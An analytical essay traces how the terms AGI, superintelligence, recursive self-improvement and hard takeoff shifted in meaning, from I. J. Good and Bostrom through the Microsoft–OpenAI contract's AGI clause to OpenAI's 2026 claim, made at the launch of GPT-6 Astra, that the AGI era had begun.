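# How AGI, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff have changed meaning

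## Where the four terms come from and how a term's meaning changes

The four terms come from the debate about the future of artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at about the human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with the gains feeding back into further improvement, though writers disagree about how much of the work people can still do for the term to apply. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is one too quick or too abrupt for people to respond to, though writers have competing ways of measuring that.

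Researchers and futurists developed these ideas between the 1960s and the 2000s, when no machine fit any of the terms. Since then, companies have used the terms in contracts and product plans, forecasters have attached dates to them, and legislators have drafted laws around them, often meaning something different by them. Readers need the original definitions, quoted where possible, to see what changed.

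### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The oldest of the arguments belongs to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a cryptologist alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, and guessed that the first one would run on "vast artificial neural circuitry". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later made the central passage familiar to futurists: Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted it at length. The reasoning goes like this:

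1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

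Good's argument is elegant, but it isn't quite the "simple and elegant proof" that James Barrat calls it on Gizmodo. The first two steps are safe because they only spell out a definition. The third has a small gap, because a machine that designs better than people do need not be able to design anything better than itself. The natural reply is that people built this machine with less skill, so a more skilled designer ought to get further.

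The fourth step contains the main uncertain assumption, that each generation gains enough design skill to make the next gain worth having. If the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, the total improvement never gets much past 21 percent, and there is no intelligence explosion. Good wrote "unquestionably" at this point but did not say in the passage how large the gains would be.

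Good also didn't say how fast the process would be. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but he didn't estimate how long the explosion would last. It was Vinge who wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. A person can accept all five of Good's steps and still expect the explosion to take decades, so a hard takeoff is an extra claim that needs its own support.

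Later retellings changed Good's argument in two places. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso about docility, which is odd because MIRI studies how to control such machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with the idea that machines would become smart enough "to make themselves smarter". Good described machines that design other machines, whereas the paraphrase describes a single machine working on itself, which is the idea behind "recursive self-improvement". The difference matters because a line of successors may need new hardware and a factory at every step, while a program that edits itself may need neither.

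### The two coinages of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice. Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used it first, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and capable AI would set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy. He used the term for the kind of AI that could do this, meaning systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that people can use "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need a human mind.

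His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. He cared about whether such a system could take a person's place, and it did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He also doubted that there would ever be a distinct human-level stage. Machines don't tire, and owners can copy them instead of schooling each one for twenty years, so he thought merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it.

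Hardly anyone picked the phrase up. People dissatisfied with the word "AI" coined it again around 2002. John McCarthy had coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. The roboticist Brooks dates the proposal to August 31, 1955. The aim then was to build a machine with the whole of human intelligence. By about 2000, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping malls.

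Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, privately called the older ambition of building AI with broad abilities "real AI". In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he recalls avoiding a doctorate in AI because computer science departments in the 1980s cared only about narrow AI. When he and Cassio Pennachin edited a book on systems with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would cause trouble, since "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

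In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says of the term that he "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other suggestions less. According to Huxiu, one of those was "synthetic intelligence". He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He liked that the term echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure, but he acknowledged that no real intelligence is completely general and that "intelligence" is loosely defined. Legg and a colleague, Marcus Hutter, once collected more than seventy definitions of it.

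So neither Gubrud nor Goertzel and Legg set a threshold for what counted as AGI, though Gubrud did describe work the machine had to do. Goertzel and Legg used the term to name an aspiration and gather people around it. Goertzel and a fellow futurist, Bruce Klein, held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference series followed from 2008. At the workshop, Goertzel realized how many AI researchers shared this ambition but kept quiet about it to protect their reputations. The conferences deliberately took no side on how to build AGI.

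In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser describes this early group as an iconoclastic community that had the term before business leaders took it over. He quotes Goertzel recalling that anyone who talked of thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". This account is fair but incomplete, because Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that a main goal of his early campaign for "real AI" was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. The term was used for promotion before any large company adopted it, so it did not begin as a neutral scientific measure that business later spoiled.

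### Bostrom's superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard definition in his 2014 book of that name: any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science.

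The earlier paper is more helpful on what counts as a superintelligence. Bostrom allowed it to be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he left open whether it was conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do many things no individual can, they are not single intellects, and they do worse than one brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

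The comparison changed slightly between the two versions, from "the best human brains" to "humans". Both versions differ more from Good's definition than from each other. Good required his machine to beat people at *all* intellectual activities, and he needed the "all" because it guarantees that machine design is included. Bostrom asked for "practically every field", so a system could in principle meet his definition and still be poor at designing AI, in which case the intelligence explosion would not follow from the definition. Few people would expect such a system, but "superintelligence" and "the thing that sets off an intelligence explosion" are separate ideas, and writers often treat them as the same.

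Vinge had also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind that the single word "superintelligence" covers. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life might never reach one human insight.

### The AI effect

Goertzel's circle thought people applied the term AI to too many things, whereas an older complaint among programmers was that people were too reluctant to call things intelligent. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Others named this reluctance the AI effect. Tesler writes in his *CV* that people usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet.

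Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and so have to deny that anything a machine can do is intelligent. The misquotation is about what software gets called, and it resembles several jokes from inside the field. *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, Garson's posting on the history of the saying, lists "If it works, it isn't AI" under 1984. It also lists a 1985 remark by Roger Schank and Larry Hunter that an AI idea in some sense stops being AI once it becomes a useful system. Garson's entry for Tesler's own line is from 2017, when Garry Kasparov quoted it.

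IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Until then many people had treated chess as a stand-in for thinking, but afterwards it mattered much less to arguments about intelligence, as Deni Ellis Béchard recounts in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation is that people dismiss a skill as merely mechanical once machines have it because they want to keep something for themselves.

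Vanity is probably part of it. But people had also assumed that beating a grandmaster took the kind of mind that could do many other things, and in 1997 Deep Blue did it and could do nothing else. On that view, people who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were correcting a bad guess. It is hard to tell afterwards whether they changed their minds out of vanity or because they had learned something, since few of them had said beforehand what would count as general intelligence.

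The first-hand accounts don't support Béchard's further claim that the concept of AGI came out of this constant raising of standards. Gubrud wanted a word for machines that could run a war economy, and Goertzel wanted AI research to return to the ambition it had in 1955.

### Operational definitions

An operational definition can stop such arguments by defining a term in advance through tests or measurements, so that observers can agree on whether something meets it. The famous example for machine intelligence is Turing's 1950 test, which doesn't require anyone to settle what thinking is. A judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

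Psychologists have long faced this drawback, because they can't measure intelligence directly, only performance on a test they have chosen to represent it. The University of Salzburg's *What is Intelligence?* says that "the definition is never the thing". The difference does no harm as long as passing the test and being intelligent go together, but it becomes awkward when a system passes and observers still don't believe it is intelligent. An operational definition can settle whether a system passed, but people may still stop caring about the test. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, and according to Scientific American the result barely made the news.

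### Four kinds of change

Most of what has happened to the four terms falls under one of four descriptions, and some episodes fit more than one.

*Lowering the bar* means changing a term so that weaker systems satisfy it. The bar for "artificial intelligence" fell between 1955 and 2000, from a machine with all of human intelligence to a filter that sorts email.

*Raising the bar* means changing a term's meaning so that systems which once satisfied it no longer do. For example, many people in 1990 would have said that a chess program as strong as Deep Blue was intelligent, but ten years later such a program no longer qualified.

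*Substituting a measure* means replacing what a term describes with something easier to count. "Human-level" computing is an example. Bostrom multiplied the brain's 10^11 neurons by about 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10^14 by scaling up from the retina. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper figure between about 2015 and 2024. He added that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. A reader who misses this would take "human-level" to describe processing speed instead of intelligence. Supercomputers have since passed both figures, but that alone did not show whether AI had reached the human level.

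*Relabelling* means giving an existing product or goal a term that already has another meaning. Before "AGI" caught on, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for nearly the same goal. But the philosopher John Searle had already used that phrase for a thesis about minds. In Goertzel's summary, the thesis is that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it does. Kurzweil was talking about what machines would be able to do, but a philosopher could easily think he was making a claim about whether they have minds. Goertzel avoided the phrase because of this possible confusion, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a disparaging term for Deep Blue.

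### When a change of meaning is legitimate

Any of these changes can be made honestly, as Bostrom shows in a note on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip of a given size was doubling every year. People later cited the law as though it were about speed, which did no harm for decades because density and speed rose together. Bostrom saw that they might stop rising together, since engineers could find ways to make computers faster without shrinking transistors. He proposed restating the law in terms of computing power per dollar and keeping the name, since the idea was basically the same. He said what the old meaning was, why the difference had begun to matter, and what he would mean from then on.

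Vinge was equally open about relabelling "singularity". He quoted an earlier use from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, and said that for him superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, so readers could see that he was using the word differently.

Something similar was bound to happen to "AGI". In 2002 no machine was either broad or as able as a person, so nobody had to decide whether the term was chiefly about breadth or ability. A machine can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, as Musser notes, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general though barely articulate. Once there were machines with a good deal of one quality and not much of the other,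 it was unclear whether they counted as AGI. Anybody who wanted to keep using the term had to specify which humans a machine should match, on how many tasks, and who checks. Goertzel and Legg had never needed to specify this, so people who answer these questions differently today can all claim some loyalty to the original meaning.

Changing a term's meaning causes problems when people keep the conclusions drawn from the old one. Good's machine would be the last invention people need ever make because it would surpass everyone at everything, including designing machines. Someone might use the same name for a system that surpasses most people at most office work. That may be a sensible definition, but it no longer follows that the system would be the last invention people need to make.

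## AGI as a clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI under terms that excluded AGI from Microsoft's license. Goertzel and Legg didn't need a threshold for AGI, but Microsoft and OpenAI did, because they might disagree about whether OpenAI had built it. The term stayed in their agreement for almost seven years, and the companies changed what depended on it more than once before removing it.

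### The charter and the first contract

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This definition is about jobs, which puts it nearer to Gubrud's idea of AGI than to Goertzel's. A machine has to outperform people, not just match them, but it may still fail at a large minority of jobs. Physical work presumably counts, since employers pay for it. Fortune (2025) worded OpenAI's definition differently, as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. A weaker system would satisfy that version, because it leaves out physical work such as plumbing and only requires the machine to match people.

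OpenAI didn't always keep to its own definition of AGI. Its announcement of Microsoft's investment (OpenAI, 2019) described an AGI as capable of "mastering a field of study to the world-expert level", and of mastering more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. That is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". A system could take over most office and factory work without matching Curie, Turing or Bach, so it mattered which description the lawyers used.

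The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defines AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition. The only difference is that the charter's "systems" has become "a highly autonomous system". The drafters may have meant nothing by the change, but a collection of specialized programs might qualify together under the plural, while the singular requires one program to meet the definition alone.

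OpenAI wanted to raise money from investors without giving them AGI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a term sheet that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent to Musk in August 2018, with a warning that investors should think of their money as a donation, since nobody could be sure what money would be for in a "post-AGI world". Under the compromise announced in 2019, OpenAI would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. OpenAI did license GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Altman told Musk in a text message that Microsoft had a copy to use in its own products.

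Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licenses and other commercial terms with OpenAI did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had the final say on when the company had attained it, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Commentators often describe the clause more sweepingly. The blogger Simon Willison writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) that Microsoft's commercial IP rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void. Under the narrower description, Microsoft would have kept its rights to GPT-3 and its pre-AGI successors but had none to the AGI system.

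Even so, Microsoft had a lot to lose. If the board had declared AGI in 2022, OpenAI could have sold the new system through one of Microsoft's rivals, or not sold it at all. So OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But OpenAI held back because it needed Microsoft's computers and more of its money, and declaring AGI on thin evidence would have antagonized its main backer. Quartz (2026) lists further investments of $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

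### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the two companies signed a new agreement, which they did not publish. The technology news site The Information reported on it in December 2024, using documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, a total of about $100 billion.

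The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's finances, not from a theory of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what investors could earn so that it could redistribute anything above the cap. By this test, AGI arrived when the early investors could collect everything due to them. Most of the $100 billion may have been Microsoft's share. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 with a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested.

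Accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the charter's definition or was added to it. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI redefine the meaning of AGI* treats $100 billion in profit as the whole definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* calls it an addition, so that a system would have to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and earn that profit. The words "only when" in The Information's report fit The Decoder's reading better, because they make the profits necessary without making them sufficient.

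Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most paid work better than people do, but the company has so far made only $20 billion in profit from it. Its profit could easily be that low if competitors had similar systems and drove the price down.

- By the charter's definition, the system is AGI. Under the 2019 arrangement the board could say so, and Microsoft would have no license to it.
- By the profit test, judged on the accounts, OpenAI is $80 billion short. The system is not AGI and Microsoft keeps its rights.

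If the $20 billion is annual profit and stays constant, the system passes the profit test at the end of the fifth year without gaining any new abilities.

OpenAI's lawyers, though, would point to the reported wording, "the ability to generate" the profits. They would argue that a machine that can do most of the world's paid work surely has the ability to make $100 billion, whatever it has made so far. Microsoft's lawyers would reply that the way to show such an ability is to make the money. The dispute would then be about business forecasts rather than accounts.

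Conversely, a system could earn $100 billion by helping people write emails and computer code, yet be unable to replace most workers. It would be AGI under Neowin's reading but not under The Decoder's.

The profit test is a clear case of substituting a measure, and it also set a higher standard for a system like the one in the example. It made some sense for both parties. Neowin speculated that they wanted a milestone they could measure, and $100 billion is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work". The test also meant that Microsoft wouldn't lose its license before its investment could pay off. The drawback for OpenAI was delay. According to The Decoder, the company didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so on actual earnings it probably couldn't have reached $100 billion until well into the 2030s.

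It is odd, then, that Microsoft was still worried in 2025 that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Windows Central reported this concern, along with the prospect of a long court fight over whether OpenAI had acted in bad faith. Perhaps Microsoft feared that OpenAI would rely on the word "ability". Or perhaps the profit test governed only some of Microsoft's rights, and OpenAI's board could still end others on its own judgment. The published accounts of the 2023 agreement don't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

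### The expert panel

Microsoft soon had a chance to address the worry, because OpenAI needed its consent to turn OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI also stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish the change by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*.

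The two companies announced their new terms on October 28, 2025. Microsoft came out with about 27 percent of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. As OpenAI (2025) set out the terms, Microsoft's rights no longer all ended together:

- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
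- It could use OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its license would be exclusive until AGI, and so would the right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period.

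The first of these changes removed most of the clause's original purpose. In 2019 the clause was meant to keep AGI from belonging to an investor. From October 2025 Microsoft could use an AGI for up to seven years, whatever the panel decided. The old barrier survived mainly in the research rights. These covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, so a panel ruling before 2030 that AGI had been reached could still have cut Microsoft off from such a model and from the methods for making the next one.

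OpenAI still had reasons to want an early verdict that AGI had been reached, because it would end the revenue share and let OpenAI sell through other clouds. Microsoft still had reasons to want a late one, but they were weaker than before, because it would keep the models anyway and recover part of its loss as a shareholder. For each dollar that OpenAI no longer paid out, Microsoft's stake would gain something like 27 cents. The deal also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others, but limited the computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. This gave Microsoft a reason to want an earlier declaration, though probably a minor one, because the companies said the limits were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

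Nothing in the announcement let Microsoft or the panel start the process, so AGI could not officially arrive until OpenAI declared it. The panel's review was a reasonable safeguard against a false declaration, but it did not prevent a late one. That protection may have been unnecessary, since the terms gave OpenAI more reason than Microsoft to want AGI declared quickly.

Critics focused on how little the companies had disclosed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complained that there was no clear definition, list of members or set of criteria. The last two complaints seem fair. The panel's verdict would serve as an operational definition of AGI, but without a published test it could settle the dispute between the companies without telling anyone else what the panel had found. Still, contracts often send technical disputes to an outside expert,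 and a few specialists would probably be quicker and better informed than a court. The Decoder also claimed that the companies with the most at stake would be deciding. That gives too little weight to the panel's independence, although it would matter a great deal who picks the members.

### What the two chief executives thought of the term

Both chief executives were skeptical of the term AGI, even though the contract depended on it. In February 2025 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in a podcast that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". In August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Two months later they signed a deal in which a finding that AGI had been achieved would end some of Microsoft's rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. After the two men appeared on a podcast together, The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own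 rules for AGI* reported that they shared no definition of AGI and no timeline for it.

The two remarks deserve different treatment, although The Decoder treats this as hypocrisy. Nadella was attacking self-declared AGI, and he had a strong commercial reason to do so in public, because Microsoft stood to lose rights when OpenAI declared it. The October deal gave him a check on such declarations. Altman's remark is harder to explain by self-interest, because OpenAI could use the term to get out of its obligations. He may have sincerely thought the term was useless, even though it was in a contract that he couldn't change alone.

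The more serious problem is that OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive as a single break. In March 2025 it wrote that it now expected the first AGI to be one step in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". That may well be a better description of how AI develops, but a license can end gradually only if the contract sets a schedule, and the October deal relied on a single verdict. If progress is continuous, the panel would have had to pick one system out of a series of similar ones, and revenue would have depended on which it picked.

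Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had meanwhile set another target, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" at that point instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. A research goal can be that vague, but if money depended on it, the other party would want the definition first.

### From a verdict to a date

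On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their own relationship had not changed. Under the heading "AGI definition and processes are unchanged," the companies referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" without giving it. So a definition did exist, contrary to what The Decoder suggested in its complaint, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the charter's definition, the profit test or some combination.

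It lasted two more months. On Sunday, April 26, Altman published a new set of principles for OpenAI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found them less concerned with a future AGI than the 2018 charter and more with the present. The next day OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement. The announcement contains no mention of AGI or of the panel. This is how the main terms compare:

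| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel's verdict | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Azure only for its developer interface, until AGI | Any provider for all products |

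The companies described the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did Field (2026) in The Verge article *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. They are almost certainly right about the license and the payments. What happened to the research methods is less certain, because the announcement doesn't cover them.

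The switch to the April terms made OpenAI's revenue share better for Microsoft if AGI was near and better for OpenAI if it was far off. Had the panel verified AGI in 2028, the October terms would have ended the payments that year, whereas the April terms continue them through 2030 unless OpenAI reaches the cap first. Had the panel still not verified AGI by 2035, OpenAI would have been paying all that time, so the April terms save it about five years of payments. OpenAI can also sell everything through Microsoft's competitors immediately, which it would have had to wait to do under the old terms, and Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a revenue share of its own.

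The companies' stated reasons were "flexibility" and "certainty". The second is a strong reason, because a court needs no expert witness to establish that it is 2031. A judge applying the charter's definition would have to decide whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most wages, which give different answers. The judge would also have to decide whether a system that does a task worse but a hundred times more cheaply outperforms the person, and whether a job still counts as economically valuable once a machine does it for almost nothing. Reasonable experts would disagree on all of this, and billions of dollars would depend on the answer.

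But a fixed date doesn't serve the purpose the clause had in 2019. The original condition was meant partly to benefit people outside the contract, on the theory that AGI was too important for an investor to own a share of its use. In a May 2023 text message, Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", which the clause was, on paper, supposed to prevent. This protection was never very secure, since it relied on OpenAI's board being willing to cut off the company that paid for its computers. The October deal had already removed most of it by extending Microsoft's license past AGI. After April 2026, OpenAI could call its systems AGI without ending Microsoft's license or its own payments, so when it stated that September that the AGI era had begun, neither company's lawyers had to decide whether that was true.

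## OpenAI's September 2026 statement that the AGI era had begun

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after its contract with Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. Astra is a language model that can also operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it might turn out to be the first AGI. Axios quoted his parting words in the title of its report, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

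### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's strongest remark was "For me personally, I do think we're there", quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). But he also left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

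Brockman was vaguer before the release, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among its previous model, Astra and the next one. The company had once expected a moment everyone would recognize as AGI, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". On this view, a system becomes AGI when most people are willing to call it that, whatever each of them means by it.

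When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI might as well use to its advantage. Sam Altman had also recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), though 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that he came close to using the second phrase but did not.

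It isn't obvious that OpenAI made this claim as a company. The main text of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but doesn't call it AGI. However, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company described Astra as the likely onset of AGI, and he gives the charter's definition. 吴 points out that "Astra is AGI" is a technical claim that people can check, while "we are in the AGI era" is open to interpretation. Brockman said the second on OpenAI's behalf and something close to the first on his own behalf. Reporters could hardly separate the two statements at a launch briefing, but dividing them this way meant that OpenAI didn't have to defend a definition of AGI.

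Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less careful, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had first written 300,000 but deleted that post, according to Fortune (2026).

Huang had made this kind of announcement before. 吴 recalls that in 2024 Huang said AI might reach AGI within five years if the term meant passing nearly every exam people have designed. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him another standard, an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company didn't have to keep its value, because Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). For AGI to have arrived in September, Huang must have meant something different by the term than he did in March,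 and he didn't say what.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly had one, since Nvidia sold the chips and had announced a plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. That incentive doesn't make the claim false, but the missing definition is a more serious objection because nobody can tell whether the claim is false without one.

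Brockman is open to the same objection. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conferences, noted in its review *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a particular definition, test or threshold. Anyone assessing the claim therefore has to use someone else's standard.

### Astra's scores

The AGI Society collected Astra's main results, most of them OpenAI's own figures:

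- 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer
- 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional work
- 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a text-only command line
- 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, with tools allowed
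- 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows
- 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, depending on the test setup

吴 thinks these results show a system that rivals or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when a job is long and its goal is vague. That description of the pattern is probably right. But most of the percentages don't show how people would do on the same tasks, so they can't by themselves place Astra above or below the human level.

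Astra's scores also don't set it apart from other models. In OpenAI's own comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, with 65.0 percent. It also led by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Any overall score high enough to make Astra AGI would therefore make Fable 5.1 AGI too.

Brockman's best argument is about computer use. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had imagined in 2015 an agent that would work through the screen, keyboard and mouse, and so could attempt anything that people do on a computer. Until recently an AI needed a purpose-built connector for each program, and many programs had none. A model that can use ordinary software can attempt many more kinds of task, and breadth is half of what Goertzel and Legg wanted "AGI" to convey. Still, the measured gain was modest. Astra scored 72.6 percent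 on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 70.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 65.7 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Speed improved more, from about 75 minutes per task with Sol to about 40 with Astra.

### OpenAI's own standards

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company's GDPval benchmark measures how well models do such work, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left it out. It is odd to announce the AGI era without the test closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

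OpenAI also has a five-level scale, made public in July 2024. The levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as an educated person, agents that act for a user, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organization. At the time, OpenAI placed itself on the verge of Level 2. Fortune (2024) speculated that the company preferred these levels to "AGI" because the term had become loaded, and that it might still skip a level or two with a "Eureka!" announcement.

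Astra acts for its users, which puts it on the third level, and it has helped prove new theorems about prime numbers, which arguably puts it on the fourth. Nobody has shown that it can run an organization, as the top level requires. If the top level is AGI, as Fortune seems to have assumed, then OpenAI lowered its standard for AGI by one or two levels when it said the AGI era had begun.

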